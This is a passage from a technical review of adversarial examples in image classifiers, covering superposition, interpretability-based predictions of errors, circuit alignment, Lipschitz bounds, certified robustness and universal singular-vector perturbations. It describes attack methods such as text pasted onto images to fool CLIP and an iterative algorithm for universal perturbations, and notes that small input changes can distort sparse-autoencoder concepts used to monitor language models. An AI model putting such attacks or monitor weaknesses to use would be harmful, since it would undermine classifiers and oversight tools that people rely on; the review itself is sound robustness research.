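The number of classes can't explain the whole pattern, although having more of them might make the task easier to attack. Ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%, while eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1%. Stevinson and colleagues report that when there were as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks changed the network's answer without also changing the correct one, although the 92.0% in the table suggests that a few errors remained. They also forced one class to stay perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then left that class's inputs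 unchanged, as the formula predicts.

Their account of transfer is more informative, because it connects the data to the arrangement of features. Rotating all the directions in a network leaves their inner products unchanged, so two networks with the same arrangement up to a rotation have the same best attacks. Transfer therefore depends on whether separate training runs produce the same arrangement. Stevinson and colleagues compared 45 pairs of networks for each of three kinds of data. When the inputs were independent, the arrangements varied and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs tended to be active in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring and neighbours on the ring tended to be active together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. Ilyas and colleagues had proposed that networks share weaknesses because they learn the same patterns from the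 data. In this experiment, networks also had to arrange what they learned in the same way to share weaknesses.

The same study tested the theory on vision transformers, which are transformer-based image classifiers, with a narrow layer of $m$ dimensions inserted before the class scores. In one example, a perturbation that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". To test whether such side effects follow from the overlap between class directions, the researchers calculated how strongly each attack's perturbation pushed the score of every class $c$ other than the source $s$ and target $t$. They then compared this with the inner products $\mathbf w_c^\top(\mathbf w_t-\mathbf w_s)$. On CIFAR-10, the correlation fell from 0.89 with two dimensions in the narrow layer to 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with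 100.

Part of this trend comes from the measurement itself. Every change in the scores has to pass through the narrow layer, and a shift that favours "car" over "truck" can depart only a little from the predicted direction in two dimensions, but far more in ten. The correlations show that overlap shapes the side effects of an attack, but the attack might succeed without those side effects.

Networks without an inserted layer can behave similarly. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary penalties like this may create vulnerabilities, but for this experiment they report only the structure of the attacks, not how often the attacks succeeded.

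Separately trained transformers also arranged their classes similarly, for instance placing "cat" close to "dog". This regularity disappeared when the researchers started from a network pretrained on millions of other images. That network made almost no errors on CIFAR-10, and its class directions were about equally spaced, in an order that varied from run to run. The researchers measured how well attacks transfer only in the artificial task, so we don't yet know whether attacks transfer less between networks trained this way.

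### More features and more robustness

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues tested this prediction in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) and found that adversarial training can increase the number of features in a network while making it more robust.

They also used sparse autoencoders, but measured how widely a layer spreads its activity over the features. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation over many inputs, the number of effective features is

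$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),$$

and the amount of superposition is $F/N$ for a layer with $N$ units. The formula is the same as for the entropy-based effective rank, with shares of activation in place of shares of the singular values. Four equally active features count as 4, while four with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 count as 2.56. On 100 toy networks, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with superposition calculated directly from the weights. The absolute numbers depend on the autoencoder's settings, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only to compare networks measured in the same way.

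They then trained networks of several designs and sizes against attacks of increasing strength. Adversarial training raised the number of effective features by up to 100% on pictures of digits or clothing from only two classes, but lowered it by up to 60% with ten classes. Among networks with a single hidden layer, the narrowest lost features on every task, while the widest gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features and the deep layers gained up to four times as many. When the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width, the deep layers no longer gained features.

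They describe two regimes. In the abundance regime, the network has spare capacity and adds features that help it resist attacks. In the scarcity regime, the task already uses most of the capacity, so the network keeps fewer features, which may overlap less. This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet-18 had to distinguish a thousand ImageNet classes and was probably short of capacity, but the two groups also used different measures and different data. The regimes also leave some results unexplained. With three classes, for example, mild adversarial training sometimes increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it below the starting point.

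The experiments refute the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. They are weaker evidence against the idea that interference makes networks vulnerable, because $F$ measures how evenly a layer uses its features, not the angles between them. A network could add features and still become less vulnerable by reducing the most damaging overlaps.

### Sufficient, necessary or the main cause?

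Superposition can be enough to cause adversarial examples. In the toy networks, the inputs contain no misleading patterns, and unlimited training data would not help, because overlapping directions are the best solution for sparse features. But when three classes are evenly spaced in a plane, they overlap and the network still always classifies them correctly, so whether superposition creates a weakness depends on how the features are arranged, not just on whether they outnumber the dimensions.

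Adversarial examples can occur without superposition, as Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, 10,000 inputs each carry a little real evidence for the label, and the attacker reverses all of it. This attack does not require unrelated features to affect the score. Calling this superposition because thousands of inputs share a single score would make the term too broad to distinguish fragile networks from robust ones, since every classifier compresses many inputs into a few scores.

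Researchers don't yet know whether storing more features than dimensions is the main cause of adversarial examples in large networks, and the most direct evidence so far counts against one version of the claim. Stevinson and colleagues measured the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 transformers under attacks that changed each input value by up to 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit.

| Dimensions before the class scores | Clean images | Corrupted images | Attacked images |
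|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

They present these figures as evidence that low capacity does not cause the vulnerability, because accuracy on corrupted images rises along with clean accuracy while accuracy under attack hardly rises. The figures are also evidence against blaming overlap between classes. With two dimensions, the average overlap was 0.61 in absolute value, exactly what ten directions spaced evenly around a plane would give. With ten dimensions it was only 0.12, close to the 0.11 of the harmless arrangement in which every class is equally far from every other. Removing most of the overlap raised accuracy under attack by about two points. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers usually have hundreds of dimensions in the last layer for only ten classes, and a standard attack still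 reduces their accuracy to zero.

The harmful overlap could instead be in earlier layers, where a network may store thousands of unnamed features. Large models also have fewer dimensions per possible output. Llama 3 8B, a language model, chooses among more than 128,000 word pieces using 4,096 dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conjecture that their mechanism applies at such scales but have not tested it there.

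Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be a primary cause of adversarial examples, but they had no way to change superposition in a real network without changing anything else. In their ResNet-18 experiments, they could only change robustness and then look for signs of superposition. Bereska and colleagues propose the reverse experiment, which would use an architecture that limits superposition and measure whether the network is harder to fool.

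## Can interpretability tools predict or explain the failures?

Interpretability researchers study a trained network's activations and weights to work out what it computes. Much of the evidence about superposition came from one of their tools, the sparse autoencoder, but they applied it to networks whose robustness they already knew. A harder test is to predict a mistake by inspecting a network, then check whether the network makes it. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues doubted that looking at hidden units could do more than confirm intuitions. Since then, a few predictions made by inspecting networks have come true.

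### Errors predicted by inspection

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) inspected GoogLeNet, the network that had labelled a panda a gibbon. They ran a million ImageNet training images through it and recorded one layer's activations, a list of several hundred numbers, at a random position in each image. An algorithm arranged the lists on a flat map, with similar lists close together. The researchers divided the map into squares, averaged the lists in each square, and used an optimiser to find an image that produces each average. This last step, called feature visualization, gives a picture that a person can try to recognise.

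They also estimated which classes each list of activations supports. If $\mathbf h$ is the list at one position and $s_c$ is the score of class $c$, the contribution of $\mathbf h$ to that class is roughly

$$\mathbf h\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf h}\,s_c ,$$

the sum of each activation times the rate at which the score rises with it. Comparing this quantity for two similar classes shows what the network uses to tell them apart.

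For "grey whale" and "great white shark", one of the pictures on the shark side looked like red stitching on a white ball. The network seemed to use the same detector for baseballs and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Carter and colleagues therefore pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's answer changed to "great white shark". When they enlarged the ball, the answer became "baseball". A detector that mostly supports "steam locomotive" also seemed to recognise divers' air tanks, which suggested a way to change the answer from "snorkel" to "scuba diver". Pasting noodles next to a frying pan was less effective at changing the answer to "wok", which fits the smaller difference the map had shown between those two classes for noodles.

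To test how often such predictions hold, the researchers tried sets of ten pasted-in pictures on 1,000 training images of the original class. The network switched to the predicted class on about two in five images, or about half when they chose the best corner and size for each image. They also pasted in patches of random noise to check whether the pictures worked merely by covering the object.

A success rate of 40% is good for a prediction made by looking at pictures, but it comes from a single network and from comparisons that looked promising. Carter and colleagues note that many pairs of classes show no such weakness, and that patches designed by an optimiser work much more reliably. Their method is therefore a poor way to attack a network, but it is valuable because it helped a person understand a weakness well enough to exploit it with an ordinary picture.

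CLIP, the network trained on captioned web images, has a weakness involving written text. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined the units in the last convolutional layer of its image component, using feature visualization and the images that activated each unit most. Of 50 units they sampled, they judged 76% interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things that each made sense, and 6% remained obscure. Many units responded to a subject in any form. One responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider".

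If a written word activates the same unit as the thing it names, adding that word to a picture should be able to change the network's answer. OpenAI's announcement of this research, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a unit that responded both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. When the researchers wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. Photographs of handwritten labels also "often" fooled the model, but the announcement gives no rate.

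It is not entirely clear how much of this came from inspecting units. According to the article's list of contributions, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read, and he proposed attacks with text once the team knew that CLIP used text to classify images. The piggy bank is a clearer example because the researchers chose the text to activate a particular unit.

The same property probably helps CLIP with distribution shift, because a unit that responds to a subject in any form is useful for recognising sketches and sculptures. OpenAI calls this breadth a possible "double-edged sword". An ordinary ImageNet classifier does not have CLIP's weakness because it cannot read. A network can therefore become more robust to one change in the data while acquiring a new kind of error.

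### Why the predictions concern visible things

A baseball and the word "iPod" are both easy to see in an image. But nobody in these studies inspected a network and predicted the faint pattern that would make it classify a panda as a gibbon, and the methods make such a prediction unlikely.

One reason is that feature visualization is designed to produce recognisable pictures. Carter and colleagues required each picture to keep its effect when slightly moved or distorted, which favours recognisable shapes. Without such constraints, an optimiser can find an image that produces the target output in an ordinary network but still looks like noise, as Salvatore and colleagues found when they sampled images that produce a given output. The network responds partly to that noise, but the constraints remove much of it from the pictures.

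An activation atlas also depends on the choice of data, because it covers only the activations that ordinary images produce. Averaging then removes small differences among them. Carter and colleagues add that their maps are little help in thinking about new combinations of directions, because the maps do not show how directions combine. An imperceptible attack may produce such a combination, since it can change many activations slightly in a way that no photograph does.

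Examining individual units can also miss things that a network plainly represents. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often tell whether a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even in which neighbourhood. They found no unit for San Francisco, and the concept did not break down into simpler ones such as "California" and "city". If this kind of search can miss a visible and familiar concept, a pattern that has no name is even harder to find.

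The baseball detector resembles superposition because one part of the network serves two purposes. But stitching and teeth look alike, so a person can guess that a network might confuse them. If unrelated features share a direction only because the network has too few dimensions to give each its own, looking at pictures wouldn't help a person guess which features the network might confuse.

### Robust networks are easier to interpret

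Adversarial training makes networks easier to interpret with these methods. Robust networks have gradients that resemble the image, and people find their feature visualizations easier to describe. Conversely, networks tend to become harder to fool when they are trained to have clearer saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer.

Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts this. If adversarial training discourages patterns that people cannot see, the patterns that remain should be visible. But adversarial training also makes a network's output change more smoothly, and a smoother function might have clearer gradients whichever patterns the network uses. The association between robustness and interpretability is therefore not enough to show which explanation is right.

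An interpretable network also doesn't necessarily use the right evidence. A gradient that outlines a duck and the lake behind it is easy to understand, but a network that relies on the lake will still fail when the duck is on grass. Moayeri and colleagues found that some adversarially trained networks depend more on backgrounds than ordinary ones do. Clear gradients may help a person notice this reliance, but they do not remove it.

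Studying robust networks also cannot replace studying ordinary ones. If adversarial training removes the invisible patterns, the robust network reveals little about how the original network used them.

### Comparing circuits across domains

Predicting which networks will fail more under distribution shift may not require anyone to recognise a concept. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) compare a network's circuits, the small sets of connected units that matter most for each class. They reason that a network that uses the same circuit to recognise dogs in photographs and in paintings will probably recognise them in sketches too.

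The method starts with a network pretrained on ImageNet, whose weights stay fixed. The researchers insert small trainable modules, called adapters, at three or more points, usually in the later layers, and train them with a new final layer on images from several domains. They then extract a circuit for each class in each training domain:

1. Set one adapter unit $u$ to zero and measure how far the score of class $k$ falls on images of that class:
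$$\Delta_u(k)=\mathbb E_{\mathbf x\in k}\big[s_k(\mathbf x)-s_k(\mathbf x\mid u=0)\big].$$
2. Keep the $K$ units in each layer with the largest effects, whether they raise or lower the score. In transformers, do the same for attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of an image.
3. Set each remaining unit to zero again and measure how much the activations of the remaining units in the next adapter layer change. Draw a connection wherever the change exceeds a small threshold.

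The result is a graph whose units and connections carry these measured effects as weights. To compare two graphs, the researchers count the small branching patterns they share, and scale the result so that identical graphs score 1. Let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in one domain and the circuit for class $j$ in another. With $c$ classes, the circuit alignment score is

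$$\text{CAS}=\frac1c\sum_i S_{ii}-\frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}S_{ij}.$$

The score is high when each class keeps its circuit across domains and different classes have different circuits. Suppose the circuits for dogs in photographs and paintings have a similarity of 0.8, those for horses 0.7, and the two pairs that mix a dog circuit with a horse circuit 0.3 and 0.2. The score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

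Banerjee and colleagues tested the score on 48 networks, which combined four architectures, four training objectives and three kinds of regularisation. They used the PACS dataset, which has seven classes in four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). They trained each network on three styles, averaged its score over pairs of those three, and measured its accuracy on the fourth. They did the same with Office-Home, which has 65 classes, and DomainNet, which has 345. The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and accuracy on the new domain, where 1 means both put the networks in the same order.

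| Predictor | Needs images from the new domain | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit alignment | No | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on held-out images from the training domains | No | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Agreement between networks | Yes | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Similarity of activations (CKA) | No | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Accuracy on familiar data is the most important baseline because it often rises together with accuracy on shifted data. Circuit alignment's correlation was 0.14 to 0.17 higher than this baseline's, a useful improvement. A complexity measure based on the spectra of the weights did much worse, with a slightly negative correlation. Another circuit-based method, which uses images from the new domain and calibration on shifted data, reached 0.98 on PACS with vision transformers, compared with 0.91 for circuit alignment.

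Two controls support the result. Circuits extracted from different images of the same PACS domain differed by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.50 for circuits from different domains, so most of the difference between domains is not sampling noise. The researchers also used an image generator to turn paintings gradually into photographs, and the score fell steadily as the style moved away from painting.

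The paper describes its question as whether a network's weights alone can predict performance under shift, but the method needs labelled images from the training domains to extract the circuits. It also needs at least two such domains. With only one, the correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52, so the score is of little use for a network trained on a single source of data. The researchers analysed adapters on fixed networks, so it is unclear how well the method would work on networks trained in full.

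The reported correlations also come from the most favourable settings. The best number of units to keep per layer was 30 for PACS, 60 for Office-Home and 164 for DomainNet, and keeping half as many lowered the correlation by about 0.05. With only five units, circuit alignment did worse than ordinary accuracy on all three datasets. The researchers give an independent reason for choosing these numbers, which is that they are close to the fewest units that preserve most of a network's accuracy. But someone facing a new domain could not check which setting predicts best.

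Much of the correlation may come from differences between training methods. Networks trained with a penalty for relying on patterns that vary between domains had both higher scores and higher accuracy than networks trained in the ordinary way. The score also ranked architectures well within a single training method, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.96. But on DomainNet's quick drawings, networks trained with the same penalty and similar scores differed in accuracy by up to 15 points.

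Banerjee and colleagues call the score "provably consistent", but this depends on an assumption. They prove that the ranking by estimated score approaches the ranking by true score as the number of sampled domains grows. To conclude that it also approaches the ranking by accuracy, they assume that a more accurate network always has a higher true score. They support this assumption with the measured correlations, and prove only that a network with perfect accuracy everywhere must preserve its circuits, under some further conditions. The theorem therefore gives no independent reason to trust the score on a new kind of shift.

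Circuit alignment ranks whole networks but does not predict which photographs they will misclassify. The study also did not test adversarial attacks, and a good alignment score need not imply resistance to them, since CARD-Deck, the leading defence against corruptions, handled shifted images well but had almost no accuracy under adversarial attack. The study did not directly change a network's alignment to see whether its accuracy changed, so preserved circuits may accompany good performance without causing it.

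### Explanations as evidence

Small changes to an input can alter the explanations that interpretability tools produce, including saliency maps. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that such changes can also alter the concepts that sparse autoencoders identify in language models. A changed explanation therefore does not prove that the network's computation changed in the same way. The researchers warn that sparse autoencoders may be unsuitable for monitoring language models unless their output can be made more stable.

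Gorton and Lewis counted extra active features when they attacked ResNet-18, but the attack may have disturbed the autoencoder's output directly, which is another reason to treat their count with caution. To show that a particular feature caused an error, a researcher would have to change that feature inside the network and see whether the answer changes. Carter and colleagues did something similar by changing the picture instead of the network. They added a baseball to it and counted how often the answer became "great white shark".

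## What do the singular values of the weights say about sensitivity?

Calculating the singular values of a weight matrix doesn't require anyone to recognise a concept inside the network. The largest singular value limits how much a layer can amplify a change in its input, and the limits for all the layers combine into one for the whole network. If the combined limit is small enough, it proves that no perturbation below a certain size can change the network's answer on a given image.

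### From spectral norms to a guaranteed radius

Suppose somebody adds a perturbation $\boldsymbol\delta$ to an image. The first weight matrix turns it into a change of $W_1\boldsymbol\delta$, which is at most $\|W_1\|$ times as long as $\boldsymbol\delta$, where $\|W_1\|$ is the matrix's spectral norm. The ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, cannot move two lists of activations farther apart, so it does not lengthen the change. The second layer can then stretch it by at most $\|W_2\|$, and so on. If $F(\mathbf x)$ is the list of class scores and the network has $K$ layers, then

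$$\|F(\mathbf x+\boldsymbol\delta)-F(\mathbf x)\|\le\|W_K\|\cdots\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|\,\|\boldsymbol\delta\| .$$

A network's Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. The product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices is an upper bound on $L$.

Szegedy and colleagues made this calculation for AlexNet in 2013. For each convolution, they used a Fourier transform to split the matrix into small ones, one per frequency, and took the largest norm. Their limits for the eight layers were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. The product of these limits is about 790,000, leaving aside AlexNet's normalisation layers.

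To turn a bound into a guarantee, compare it with the margin $M$, the gap between the highest score and the next highest. The most efficient way to close the gap is to lower one score and raise the other equally, so a change of length $s$ in the list of scores can close it by at most $\sqrt2\,s$. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

$$\|\boldsymbol\delta\|<\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these guarantees, points out that computing it takes only one run of the network once $L$ is known. Any upper bound on $L$ can be used in its place, although a larger bound gives a smaller radius. If the top two scores are 5 and 3 and the bound is 10, the radius is $2/(10\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.14. With AlexNet's bound of 790,000, a guarantee against changes of length 1 would require the top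 score to exceed the second by more than 1.1 million.

The certificate guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same. If a network confidently classifies a dog as a frog, the certificate proves that it will make the same mistake on every nearby image. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least a stated size. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

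### Why the bound is loose

Two small matrices show why a large bound does not prove that a network is fragile:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix on the left has a spectral norm of 3, so the bound is 9. But the first layer stretches only the first direction and the second layer stretches only the second, so no input grows by more than a factor of 3. Two linear layers reach the bound only if the first layer's top left singular vector $\mathbf u_1$, the direction of its most stretched output, lines up with the second layer's top right singular vector $\mathbf v_1$, the direction that layer stretches most. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* calls the failure to line up misalignment and gives it as one reason why the product of spectral norms is a bad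 estimate.

The nonlinearity loosens the bound further. A network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of a number as $\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$. Its weight matrices are the column $(1,-1)^\top$ and the row $(1,1)$, each with a norm of $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. The true Lipschitz constant is 1, because only one of the two units is active at a time. Multiplying the matrices together before taking the norm gives 0, which is too low, because the two units cancel without the ReLU. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the product bound holds for any nonlinearity with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and ignores that the slope of a ReLU is never negative. This network would reach the bound of 2 if the second unit could have a slope of −1 while the first had a slope of 1.

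Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, estimated the size of these effects for layers in which one singular value is much larger than the rest and the singular vectors point in random directions. In the worst case, each ReLU keeps exactly the entries of $\mathbf u_1$ that match the corresponding entries of $\mathbf v_1$ in sign. Even then the overlap is only about $1/\pi$, so a network with five linear layers has a Lipschitz constant about $\pi^4\approx 100$ times smaller than the bound. This is a best case for how far the constant falls below the bound. In trained networks the second singular value may be close to the first, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that singular vectors in different layers are not independent.

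Calculating the exact Lipschitz constant is impractical. Scaman and Virmaux proved that the problem is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. The exact constant would also describe only the inputs where the network is most sensitive, and the network may be much less sensitive near ordinary photographs.

### A small norm is not enough

Dividing the last layer's weights and offsets by 1,000 makes every score 1,000 times smaller. The network still classifies every image the same way, including every adversarial example. The Lipschitz constant and the margin both shrink by the same factor, so the certified radius is unchanged. A low spectral norm is therefore evidence of robustness only when the margin is also known.

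A large margin alone doesn't prove that a network is robust either. Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary network, ResNet-56, with a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, using the same CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a change of length about 0.07 was enough to erase it. The other network had a certified radius of about 0.24, so it could tolerate a change more than three times as long, even though that radius implies a margin of only 0.34, about a thirtieth of the ordinary network's.

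### Training the spectrum

Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising each layer's bound during training. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, did this by penalising large spectral norms. They were motivated by sensitivity to perturbations, but they claimed better accuracy on new data, not a guarantee against attacks.

Parseval networks control the whole spectrum. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, kept each weight matrix close to orthogonal, meaning that all its singular values are close to 1. *Laplacian Networks* (2018) writes the penalty and the resulting weight update as

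$$R(W)=\frac\beta2\,\|W^\top W-I\|^2,\qquad W\leftarrow(1+\beta)W-\beta\,WW^\top W .$$

The update does not change the singular vectors and replaces each singular value $\sigma$ with $(1+\beta)\sigma-\beta\sigma^3$. With $\beta=0.5$, repeated updates take a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. A value of 1.2 drops to 0.94 and then rises towards 1. Cisse and colleagues reported that their networks matched the best accuracies of the time on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and were more robust to adversarial examples than ordinary networks. But Brau and colleagues note that computation limits training to a few such updates after each step, so the weights end up only nearly orthogonal and the limit on the Lipschitz constant is not strict.

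Later designs, known as 1-Lipschitz networks, enforce the limit exactly, at least in theory. One method trains an unrestricted matrix $\theta$ and uses $\exp(\theta-\theta^\top)$, which is orthogonal for any $\theta$, as the weight matrix. Another restricts each training update so that the weight matrix stays orthogonal.

Orthogonal weights also remove the main source of slack in the bound, misalignment between layers, because an orthogonal matrix stretches all directions equally. Such a matrix has full rank and a condition number of 1, so these networks are as far from low rank as possible. The ReLU still limits what they can compute. If each matrix in the absolute-value example may have a norm of at most 1, the network can produce only $|x|/2$. Many 1-Lipschitz networks therefore replace the ReLU with a function that preserves more of the change, such as sorting the activations in small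 groups or taking absolute values directly. Brau and colleagues note that the ReLU does work if each layer adds its result to its input.

The network still has to learn large margins. For a target radius $\epsilon$, one loss function is

$$\max\{0,\ \sqrt2\,L\,\epsilon-M\},$$

where $M$ is the correct class's lead over its nearest rival. The loss is zero once the correct class leads by enough to certify the image. Without such an incentive, a 1-Lipschitz network can issue valid certificates with radii close to zero.

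The transformer, today's most successful architecture, is hard to fit into this scheme because its attention mechanism multiplies parts of the input by one another. The mechanism's sensitivity therefore grows with the input, and standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### How much can researchers certify?

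In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoided both attention and convolution. They proved that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it only shifts the picture. The proof assumes that the picture wraps around at its edges. Their network mixes information between positions by shifting some channels, and uses orthogonal matrices for everything else. This let them train networks with up to two billion parameters, while most earlier certified networks had at most 32 million.

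The previous best results came from BRONet, the network in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). The table compares the results of BRONet and LipNeXt with accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Both networks were trained on extra images from an image generator.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Limit on the change | Accuracy within the limit | Evidence |
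|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 87.2% | Length 0.14 | 78.3% | Proof |
| LipNeXt | 92.7% | Length 0.14 | 81.7% | Proof |
| LipNeXt | 92.7% | Length 0.28 | 68.6% | Proof |
| LipNeXt | 92.7% | Length 0.42 | 55.8% | Proof |
| Ilyas and colleagues' adversarially trained network | 90.8% | Length 0.25 | 82.5% | Attack |
| Ilyas and colleagues' adversarially trained network | 90.8% | Length 0.5 | 70.9% | Attack |
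| Wu and colleagues' transformer | 95.8% | 8/255 per value | 75.0% | Attack |

LipNeXt's 81.7% and the transformer's 75.0% aren't directly comparable because their limits are very different. LipNeXt's limit is a length of 0.14, or 36/255, which is enough to change a single value by 36 brightness steps or every value by less than one step. The transformer's limit of 8/255 per value allows changes about twelve times as long.

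The fairer comparison is with the network that Ilyas and colleagues trained in 2019, because the attacks on it were also limited by total length. It got 70.9% right under attacks of length 0.5, whereas LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only 55.8% at the smaller length of 0.42. Some of this gap may be errors that the attack missed. The rest comes from cautious certificates or from accuracy lost by restricting the weights. Hu and colleagues did not report LipNeXt's accuracy under attack, so these figures don't show how large each part is.

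Certifying larger changes tends to lower accuracy elsewhere. Among networks trained without generated images, an older design called AOL had the highest certified accuracy for changes of size 0.42, at 49.0%, compared with 43.3% for a LipNeXt with 256 million parameters. But AOL classified only 71.6% of clean images correctly, while LipNeXt classified 85.0% correctly.

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is much wider on ImageNet. LipNeXt reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% for changes of length up to 0.14, with 57.0% accuracy on clean images. A version trained for larger changes reached a certified accuracy of 22.4% at a length of 1. Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained network got 71.0% right under attacks that changed each value by up to 4/255. Such a change can have a length of about 6 on an image of 150,528 values.

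Researchers can also certify a network without restricting its spectrum. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomized smoothing alongside Lipschitz networks as the best current methods for changes with a limit on total length. Smoothing runs any classifier on many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the two leading classes have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the certified radius is

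$$\frac\sigma2\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

With only two classes and an error rate of $\mu$ under noise, this equals $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, the distance that Ford and colleagues derived for a linear classifier. For the vote, this distance is guaranteed whatever the shape of the original classifier's boundary. However, the guarantee holds only with high probability, and each image takes thousands of runs of the classifier. A smoothed classifier can be provably stable even if the spectral norms of its weights are very large.

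Certificates can also be wrong because of how software computes them. Programs often estimate a spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration by Tobler's team in which a flawed program certified 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

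### Perturbations from singular vectors

Spectral norms limit the size of a network's response but do not identify the perturbation that causes it. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, found damaging perturbations from the singular vectors of a different matrix, the Jacobian. For a hidden layer $i$, the Jacobian $J_i(\mathbf x)$ contains the rate at which each activation in the layer changes with each pixel of the image $\mathbf x$. It combines the weights of all layers up to $i$ with the slopes of their nonlinearities at that image, so it already accounts for misalignment between layers. A small perturbation $\boldsymbol\delta$ changes the activations by about $J_i(\mathbf x)\,\boldsymbol\delta$.

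If the attacker has a limit on the perturbation's total length, the pattern that changes the activations most is the Jacobian's first singular vector $\mathbf v_1$. Khrulkov and Oseledets wanted a limit on each pixel and one pattern for many images, so they generalised the problem:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_j\|J_i(\mathbf x_j)\,\boldsymbol\delta\|_q^q\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\boldsymbol\delta\|_\infty=10 .$$

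Here $\|\mathbf z\|_q^q$ adds up the $q$-th powers of the absolute entries of $\mathbf z$, and the limit is 10 of the 255 brightness steps. They mostly used $q=10$, which gives most weight to the activations that change most. The method repeats three steps:

1. Multiply the current pattern by the Jacobian of each image to find how it would change the layer's activations.
2. Raise the size of each change to the power $q-1$, keep its sign, and multiply by the transposed Jacobians to find how each pixel contributes.
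3. Set each pixel of the pattern to +10 or −10, according to the sign of its contribution.

The combined Jacobian for 64 images could take about 30 terabytes to store, but the method needs only the Jacobian's products with vectors, which gradient software can compute. The method does not need the images' labels. The fast gradient sign method is the special case that uses a single image and replaces the hidden layer with the loss.

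Khrulkov and Oseledets used 64 images to compute patterns that changed the answers of VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 on 52%, 60% and 44% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. With $q=5$, the rate for VGG-19 rose to about 63%. An earlier method needed about 3,000 images to reach around 60%. The patterns also transferred between networks. The VGG-19 pattern changed VGG-16's answers on 60% of photographs and ResNet-50's on 47%, more than those networks' own patterns did. A 2024 follow-up, *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, extended the method to patterns that change only a limited number of pixels.

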